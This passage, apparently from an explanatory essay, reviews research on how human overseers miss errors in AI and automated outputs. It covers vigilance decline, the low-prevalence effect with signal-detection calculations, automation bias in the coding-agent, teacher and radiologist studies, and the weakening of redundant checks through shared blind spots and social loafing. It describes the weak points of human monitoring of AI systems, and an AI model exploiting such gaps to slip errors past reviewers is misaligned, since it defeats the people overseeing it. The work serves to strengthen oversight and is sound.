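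On balance, the later evidence favours a shifting criterion and mind-wandering over exhausted attention as explanations for the vigilance decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, doubt that any single theory is enough, but they describe new experiments in which more motivated or interested people showed less mind-wandering and a smaller decline. That would be surprising if they had run out of attention.

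How far this applies to overseers depends largely on whether the evidence stays on the screen. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a proposed code change stays there until someone deals with it. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, surveying the field in 1971, expected no decrement for signals that persist. The decrement also seems small when the task calls for judgment rather than sharp eyesight. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley gave people 1.5 seconds to decide whether a column of four numbers came from a normal or an abnormal source. Attention lapsed more often by the end, but people had become better at estimating the average, and overall performance changed little.

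An overseer watching a live feed of an agent's actions is therefore the most likely to suffer a vigilance decrement. Someone correcting a report can go back a paragraph if their mind wanders.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

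The low-prevalence effect comes mostly from a change in the criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with rare targets to one in which about half the trials had a target. People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so 1.80 is probably too high, but Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

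People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each image. A reviewer might stop halfway through a long AI-written report because the last thirty reports were fine.

The effect also appears with images of the kind that AI developers pay people to label. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion before each block.

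### When people start flagging more

A 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues found the opposite. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. People also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals as clear examples became rare.

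In signal detection terms, their criterion became more lenient. A reviewer can't show both effects at the same time, so it matters which one to expect.

Feedback seems to account for much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe follow-up classification experiments in which people widened the category when they weren't told whether their answers were right and became stricter when they were. People who get feedback after every answer are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, someone who has said "no" fifty times in a row may begin to wonder whether they are applying the category too narrowly.

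The lenient shift is harder to reproduce when people search for a definite target. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu and colleagues gave novices and experts the blood-cell task. With feedback, both groups became stricter when cancerous cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted significantly. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices became more lenient when fractures were rare, while experts became stricter. The statistical evidence for that difference between the groups is fairly weak.

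Feedback probably matters because it teaches people how rare the targets are. The students in Epping and colleagues' experiment received no feedback in the main part and still missed half the cancerous cells, which makes sense if being told the proportion had the same effect. So we should expect the prevalence effect in reviewers who know that flaws are rare. Reviewers who don't know this and are applying a vague category should instead widen the category.

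A developer who approves an agent's commands usually knows that dangerous ones are rare, because nothing bad has happened after the last few hundred. The developer also quickly notices when they have refused a harmless command, because the agent stalls, but a harmful command that they approve may go unnoticed for weeks. Both facts are likely to make the developer demand stronger evidence before refusing a command.

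By contrast, someone rating chatbot answers for "disrespectful tone" may never hear whether a rating was right. If a new model stops producing insults, the rater may start to flag answers that are merely curt. The number of answers flagged as disrespectful could then stay flat while the model improves, because raters have become stricter.

### A sensible rule with the wrong costs

It can be reasonable to become stricter when flaws are rare. Suppose that a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, and that a share p of the outputs are flawed. The reviewer should flag an output if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

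β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

The first factor is the number of sound outputs for each flawed one. When it is large, even a small chance of flagging a sound output adds up to many false alarms. With the bell curves used earlier to define d′ and c, the best criterion is

c = ln(β)/d′

and the share of flaws caught is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

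For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, β is 1 and c is 0 if half the outputs are flawed. The reviewer then catches Φ(1), or about 84%, of the flaws. If 1% of the outputs are flawed, β is 99 and c is 2.30, so the reviewer catches Φ(−1.30), or about 10%. The table gives the results for 10,000 outputs.

| Share flawed | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms |
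|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 4,207 (84%) | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 461 (46%) | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10 (10%) | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84 (84%) | 16 | 1,571 |

If a missed flaw and a false alarm really are equally bad, the reviewer who misses 90 of the 100 flaws is making the right choice, because catching another 74 would mean more than 1,500 extra false alarms.

But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, β goes back to 1 and the reviewer should again catch 84% of errors. Keeping the strict criterion would then do as much harm as about 8,900 false alarms, compared with about 3,100 for the lenient one. So an attentive reviewer can miss nearly all the rare errors by following a sensible rule but underestimating the harm of a miss.

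The same rule might explain some of the misses by Anthropic's testers. If one command in fifty is dangerous, a reviewer who has a d′ of 2 and considers misses and false alarms equally bad should catch only about 17% of the dangerous commands. But when a command is clearly dangerous, anyone who reads it ought to have a d′ well above 2.

Reviewers can easily become more reluctant to flag errors than their organisation would want, because a false alarm takes up their own time at once, while the harm from a miss often falls on somebody else. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type a corrected value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

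The same experiment offered some participants a bonus for high accuracy, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. Even if it had worked, it might not have helped with rare errors, because a reviewer who maximised accuracy at a 1% error rate would match the third row of the table.

Paying more for the rare targets themselves does better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards favoured them, although prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. (Another approach is to make flaws less rare by adding seeded errors.)

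### As AI errors become rarer

As a model improves, p falls, and if nothing else changes, its reviewers should catch a smaller share of the flaws that remain. The reviewer in the example still misses fewer flaws overall, 90 at a 1% error rate compared with 539 at 10%. But the review reduces the 1% error rate only to about 0.9%, whereas it cuts the 10% rate nearly in half.

A d′ of 2 may also be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. About a quarter of their judgments concerned planted errors. At a 1% error rate, with the same d′ and with misses and false alarms equally bad, an overseer using the best criterion would catch almost no errors. A better model's remaining errors might also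 be subtler, which would lower d′ further.

Reviewers also have to decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks exponentially with time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and C the time it costs later if nobody finds it. One more minute of checking pays for itself as long as the chance that an undetected error remains is above

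κ/(C − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and C at 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. A worker whose drafts have a 10% error rate should check each for about 12 minutes, and one whose drafts have a 2% error rate should check each for about 4. Both then let through errors in about 0.85% of drafts. If the drafts' error rate is already below the threshold, checking isn't worth the time. So in this model, until the error rate falls to 0.85%, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't make the results more reliable.

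The model assumes that workers know the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they don't, using AI reviewers instead of people. When the reviewers were told that errors were a tenth as common as they actually were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate.

Human reviewers also need an incentive to keep checking carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in work summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that motivating careful oversight costs more as AI errors become rarer. For example, if a company pays a bonus for each error caught and the error rate falls tenfold, the bonus must be ten times larger to keep the same reward for an hour of careful work.

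People may not adjust as far as these calculations suggest. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. This smaller adjustment would be a mistake if all errors were equally harmful, but it offers some accidental protection when misses are much more harmful than other errors.

Recent experiments on AI advice don't yet test the prediction directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, varying the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions had no meaningful effect on reviewers' performance. This is slight evidence against the idea that people quickly adjust their checking to the error rate they experience.

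In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made errors increasingly common. They had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the system's actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

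In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and participants rejected 58% of them. The first block had one wrong recommendation and nine right ones, so accuracy over all ten doesn't show how often participants caught the wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants caught a larger share of errors as errors became more common, as the prevalence effect would predict.

It did find something closer to memory distrust. Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI system's answer. Their unaided accuracy showed no significant decline over the four blocks, but their confidence in those unaided answers fell. Every block used the same ten recordings in a new order, so these people were re-checking, and they lost confidence without getting measurably worse. (In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched sound and picture, but confidence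 had already fallen by the third.)

However, participants may have doubted themselves because the system contradicted them more and more often, rather than because they heard the same recordings again. They believed the system was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the contradictions therefore led them to question their own judgment instead of the system's. A comparison group whose system stayed 90% accurate throughout would have shown how much of the doubt came from repetition.

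## Automation bias: confidence that stays high when errors are missed

Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study came to doubt their own answers. More often, research on people who check machines describes the opposite problem, in which someone accepts a wrong output and feels sure of it. The usual explanation is automation bias, which means relying on the machine instead of looking for evidence.

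### From flight simulators to coding agents

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before anyone reviewed the work of AI agents. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. For example, a developer makes an error of omission by overlooking a bug because the automated tests passed, and an error of commission by deleting a file because a coding agent wrongly listed it as unused.

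In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only their flight instruments. *Automation*, a study that compared people on the same events with and without an aid, attributes such omission errors to the aid itself rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error. An aid can therefore improve its users' performance on most cases and worsen it on the few it gets wrong, and an average over all cases may hide the harm.

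The related term complacency means watching a machine less closely because it has been reliable, whereas automation bias concerns what people base their decisions on. A complacent developer might not open the code at all, while a developer with automation bias might read it and still base the decision on the agent's summary. Watching a reliable machine less closely is a fault only if people watch it less than the risk justifies.

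Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew with computerised displays, in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots more accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful people tend to feel responsible. When pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is nearly the reverse of memory distrust, because these pilots reported checking evidence that never existed.

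### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for similar lapses in people who supervise a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One described checking the system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several had noticed such lapses only when something went wrong, such as an AI tool citing an article that did not exist.

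The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In each task, participants asked the agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

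The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. One function with a silent defect calculated what members owed but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

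Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. We can work out where the other 43 attempts failed from the study's counts of what participants did in each task.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
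| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, these people went beyond the required checks, so a log of their activity would show them reviewing the code. But their checks usually could not have revealed the defect. For instance, asking the agent to "check" its own code looks like verification but leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong. This problem is different from approval fatigue, and slowing down approvals would not obviously fix it.

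After each task, people rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), people gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In four of the failures, people had seen the defect but could not fix it. Even if all four of those ratings were high, people were highly confident in at least 30 of the 39 failures where they never noticed anything wrong.

Confidence was nearly useless as a warning. In the first three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when people fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Only 1 of 12 people fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08. Skill mattered much more. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident.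 (The ratings aren't probabilities, but a reviewer who is right 39% of the time should presumably choose something lower than 4.)

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. But finding the defect may partly explain both differences, since repairing it takes extra time and someone who has found it has good reason to feel thorough. To use either measure as an early warning, researchers would have to record it before the person finds anything.

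### Better results in the second round

Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first round. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set is not a good explanation for the improvement.

The success rate nearly doubled in the second round, which suggests that a few repetitions were not enough to erode judgment. People went beyond the required checks about as often as before, in just over 91% of tasks, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The share whose checks produced evidence of the defect also rose, from 42% to 57%, though that change could be due to chance.

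It is unclear whether the participants improved because of practice or feedback, since everyone had both. By the second round, they were used to the interface and to reading this agent's code, but most had also learned that code could pass every check and still be wrong. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. We would expect this from someone who now thinks flaws are more common, and it is the prevalence effect in reverse.

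The researchers could have separated the effects of practice and feedback by showing the results to only half the participants. If the other half had improved as much, practice would be the better explanation. The distinction matters because overseers seldom get such feedback, and practice without it could have no effect or make them more complacent as apparent successes accumulate.

The experiment also covered only six tasks, so it is weak evidence about how carefully a developer reviews the two-hundredth change of the day. It measured whether people repaired defects, but not whether they also began to "fix" correct code. Some of the improvement could therefore come from greater suspicion, although people would need more than suspicion to repair a function.

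Average confidence barely changed between the rounds, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. It was better justified in the second round only because performance had improved. Learning that they had passed flawed code did not make people noticeably less sure of the code they passed next.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible agent failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The researchers say the results suggest, but do not prove, that a visible failure makes people more alert and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

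Fading alertness explains these numbers less well than it seems to. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their extra alertness had merely worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Perhaps one correct result made people more trusting than they were at the start. With six people, though, it seems at least as likely that the group happened to include weaker programmers.

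### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

The programmers had no human colleague to compare with the agent, so they might have trusted a person's code just as much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this possibility in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with an incorrect proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark and told others that an AI system had.

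A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. For some teachers it was 8, so the proposed 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The outcome measured was how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. Accepting the 5 unchanged would leave a gap of 3 points.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
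|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When marks were too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought it came from an AI system. The headline figure of a 22% larger gap is based on the adjusted difference of 0.300. The raw averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the AI label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

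When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers still left an average gap of nearly 1.4 points. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3, so most of the uncorrected error was unrelated to AI. The gaps were even larger for lenient marks under both labels. Many teachers may have stayed close to the mark they were shown, or been reluctant to mark a student down. Without the colleague label for comparison, the experiment would have made automation bias look several times larger than it was.

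The reason for the extra deference is less clear. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. A statistical analysis in the paper supports this, linking most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. Yet on average the teachers rated the AI system as less able than a human colleague, even when its mark was harsh. They also rated the graders after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

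Each teacher judged one exercise and did not rate their confidence. The experiment is good evidence that an AI label can change a verdict, but it can't show whether a teacher's judgment or confidence would change after a hundred exercises.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have people look for evidence themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tried this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Their work is on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what you already believe.

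Over several weeks, participants answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated each answer's probability. They then saw the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a third. Half the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

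The lists did not help, as people who had them got 73% of questions right and people without them got 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so participants who spent 20 minutes on each question did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would have helped a non-expert find GPT-4's mistakes.

After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Based on their notes, this may be because several found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support for it.

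Finding no objection is some evidence that an answer is right, so this reasoning isn't foolish. But a person who gives such evidence its proper weight should become less confident in wrong answers on average. Suppose that 75% of the answers are right, and that research turns up an objection to 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If a participant finds no objection, their confidence should rise from 75% to 82%. If they find one, it should drop to 43%. For the wrong answers, average confidence after the research would be

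0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 66%,

which is lower than the 75% they started with. The average falls whatever numbers one chooses, as long as the research is informative and people know how informative it is. The actual rise therefore suggests that participants overestimated what it meant to find nothing, and confirmation bias would have that effect.

Another possibility is that websites also tend to mislead on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, since it learned from a large amount of internet text. Participants would then have treated two versions of the same mistake as independent support. In either case, they ended up more confident in a wrong answer, which is worse than not checking if the extra confidence discourages others from checking.

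Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it catches none of the model's errors outside what the person already knows. The longer conversations may also have been about harder questions, just as people replayed the dots more often when they were unsure of them.

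### Radiologists and fact-checkers who listened too little

Other experiments have found that people give AI predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI model matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

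The radiologists had not ignored the model. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own. To find out whether that was far enough, the researchers fitted a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. For someone who weighs both sources correctly, b and d both equal 1. The researchers call it automation bias when b is greater than d and automation neglect when b is smaller. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which is automation neglect.

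For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is evidence of 4 to 1 in favour. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 1 to 1, so the radiologist's estimate should rise to 50%. With the estimated weights, it would rise only to about 30%.

If that were their only mistake, AI predictions could still never make them worse, because a person who moves too little is at least moving in the right direction. In fact the predictions made radiologists less accurate when the AI model was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a second mistake, which is treating the model's prediction as independent of their own reading although both come from the same X-ray. If both have noticed the same shadow, the prediction adds little, but the radiologist counts the shadow twice. (The participants in the Lojban and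 law experiment may have done something similar with GPT-4 and the web.)

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found under-reliance in a different group. They paid about 1,500 members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with the help of GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was true. Participants could search online and learned the right answer after each statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o (73.3%). They did better than GPT-4o when it was uncertain, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

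These people were mainly overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. They gave GPT-4o's predictions roughly the right weight, but their overconfidence led them to override those predictions too readily.

The same people also showed a sign of complacency. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when the model was undecided. So they looked less for their own evidence when the AI was most confident, yet still followed its prediction less often than they should have. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort did little damage to accuracy in this task.

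### What decides between too much reliance and too little

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the cases they used. A reviewer might side with the AI system in 70% of their disagreements, whoever is right. In an experiment that includes only the system's errors, this looks like serious over-reliance. But the same reviewer also wrongly overrules the system in 30% of the disagreements where it is right, which is under-reliance. The Greek teachers saw only wrong marks, so their experiment could not have shown whether they also distrusted correct ones. The radiologists, most of whom were less accurate than the model, worked on ordinary cases, so moving closer to its answers would often have helped.

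The right amount of reliance therefore depends on how accurate the AI system and the reviewer are, and on how much their information overlaps. But people's actual reliance seems to depend on other things as well.

One difference between these groups is whether the reviewers had an opinion of their own. The radiologists could read the X-ray and the fact-checkers could look up the statement, and both gave their own view a lot of weight. Few of the freelancers could have had a firm view on Lojban grammar, and the programmers had not written their own version of the function to compare with the agent's. Reviewers without an independent answer have little to compare with the machine's answer, so they look for faults in it and tend to accept it if they find none.

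The form of the output probably matters too. A reviewer can see that a probability of 60% leaves room for doubt, but finished code that passes its checks gives no hint of where to look for errors. No single experiment here varied both the form of the output and the reviewer's expertise, so the size of each effect is unknown. The programmers did respond to visible signs of trouble, though, and readily dealt with code that failed its checks.

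People may also check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and would have checked more if they had mattered. This gives some reason to expect fewer errors in serious work, but accountability may not be enough, since imposing it made no significant difference in the experiment with pilots.

Most AI oversight is more like the programmers' task than the radiologists'. A developer reviewing an agent's work usually sees the finished result before working out their own answer, often without any number showing how likely it is to be wrong. Over-reliance is therefore the more likely error in these reviews. Under-reliance may be more likely when an overseer sees an accurate system's risk score beside a case they know well.

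### The opposite of memory distrust

Unlike people in the stove experiments, who were usually right but felt unsure, Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers felt sure about the silent defects but were wrong more often than not. The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own information, and the freelancers' research made them more confident in wrong answers. The evidence on people who check AI outputs therefore points mostly to overconfidence in their decisions. However, none of these experiments randomly varied how much checking people had already done, so they can't show that repetition is the cause.

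Like the analyst who rereads the market report, a developer could be unsure which tests they ran on a function but still be sure that it works. A record would show which tests they ran. But if those were the kind that most of the programmers ran, the record would only make the developer more confident in code that is still wrong.

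## Several checkers for one output

A programmer who feels sure that a faulty function is correct has little reason to look at it again, so an obvious remedy is to have somebody else check it. Redundant checking helps to the extent that the second reviewer catches errors the first one missed.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error that gets past one reviewer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The share that gets past both is then

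0.2 × 0.2 = 4%,

and a third reviewer of the same quality would cut it to 0.8%.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to a person who misses 20% of laboratory hazards and an AI system that misses 30%. Together they would miss 6%. If the person were tired and missed half the hazards, the pair would miss 15%. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the person and the system miss hazards independently. Without that assumption, the first pair could miss between 0% and 20% of the hazards, depending on how much their misses overlap.

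Two reviewers often have the same blind spots. Suppose that neither can recognise one error in ten, perhaps because it concerns a tax rule that neither has heard of. If each also misses 11.1% of the other errors, each still misses 20% overall. But the share that gets past both is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11.1%,

nearly three times as high as before. A third reviewer with the same gap in their knowledge would only bring it down to 10.1%. A manager couldn't detect this problem from the reviewers' individual miss rates, which are 20% in either case.

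Reviewers may also take less care because they know somebody else is checking. If each then misses 40% of errors, 16% get past both even if their misses are independent. That is barely better than one careful reviewer, and it takes twice as many people. The last row of the table combines the two problems.

| | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20% | 4% |
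| Shared blind spot | 20% | 11.1% |
| Less effort, independent misses | 40% | 16% |
| Less effort and shared blind spot | 40% | 20% |

In that last case, two reviewers catch no more than one careful reviewer working alone.

### Whether people try less hard beside another checker

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. People tend to do it more when nobody can identify their contribution, when their partner performs well, and when both do the same task. All three conditions are common in redundant checking. But people sometimes work harder in a team, for example to make up for a weak partner.

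*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort when their partner is a machine. In the study, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. The others believed a robotic arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Every defect in the first 240 images had a mark, but five in the last 80 did not.

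Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups examined about the same area of each board, took about as long, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working after the robot looked at the boards without fully processing what they saw. If so, an employer who tracked time per board would not notice the problem.

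The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided one. The prevalence effect could also explain it. The students working alone found defects from the start, while those with the robot went through 240 images without seeing an unmarked defect. They may have missed more because unmarked defects had become so rare, not because they were leaving the work to a partner. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need another group that worked alone and saw no defects until the last 80 images.

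Even when the students were less attentive, they and the robot together found 93% of the 24 defects in the last 80 images, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. The robot correctly marked 19 defects and the students found another 3.3. Students working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment. But because of the loss of attention, the students working with the robot missed about twice as many defects as they would have if they had searched as well as those working alone.

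People seem to keep up their effort better when they can't see the other checker's results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only one image in ten. Some people worked alone, and others were told they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Neither inspector saw the other's marks.

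Nobody seemed to loaf. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9% between them. Two independent people who each found 39.8% would be expected to find

1 − 0.602² ≈ 64%.

The pairs beat this figure because their members individually found somewhat more than the people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Given the members' own detection rates, pairs whose misses were independent would have found about 73%, so the members' misses overlapped only slightly. However, misses are unusually likely to be independent in this task. Everyone knows what an E looks like, so a miss probably comes from a hurried glance, and a second person is unlikely to hurry over the same places. By contrast, two reviewers of an AI-written report may both believe the same plausible falsehood however long they look at it.

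In a second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from their partner. A script had actually marked every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last 80 images, second inspectors found 3.05 of nine targets on average, and people working alone found 3.21. Only the difference in time between first and second inspectors was statistically reliable, but with about 19 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate amount of loafing.

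Second inspectors also marked fewer harmless spots than people working alone, which suggests that they used a stricter criterion for marking a spot. Cymek reports that first and second inspectors together found 67% of the targets in the last 80 images. However, this total combines people who never saw each other's marks, so it doesn't show how well a pair would do if they actually shared their results.

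Loafing was clearer in earlier studies that Cymek reviews. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked product quality while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a highly reliable first checker's verdicts checked much less, while those who could not see any verdicts kept up their effort. The pairs still found more faulty products than individuals did. In another study, two people monitored an automated system at the same time, and both cut back so much that together they checked about as many of its decisions as one person did alone. People also spent less time reviewing a document and missed more errors when they followed a very reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

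Cockpit crews are a well-known case in which a second person did not help. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, under several kinds of instructions. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow its wrong directions when other instruments contradicted them.

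If individuals missed 40% of such problems, independent pairs should miss only 16%. Equal miss rates therefore suggest that crew members made the same mistakes, that they put in less effort, or that the crew failed to act on a problem one of them had noticed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because, as Cymek points out, it did not measure each person's effort. In a cockpit, both people also look at the same automated aid, which gives them a common source of error.

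### Double checks on wards and in breast screening

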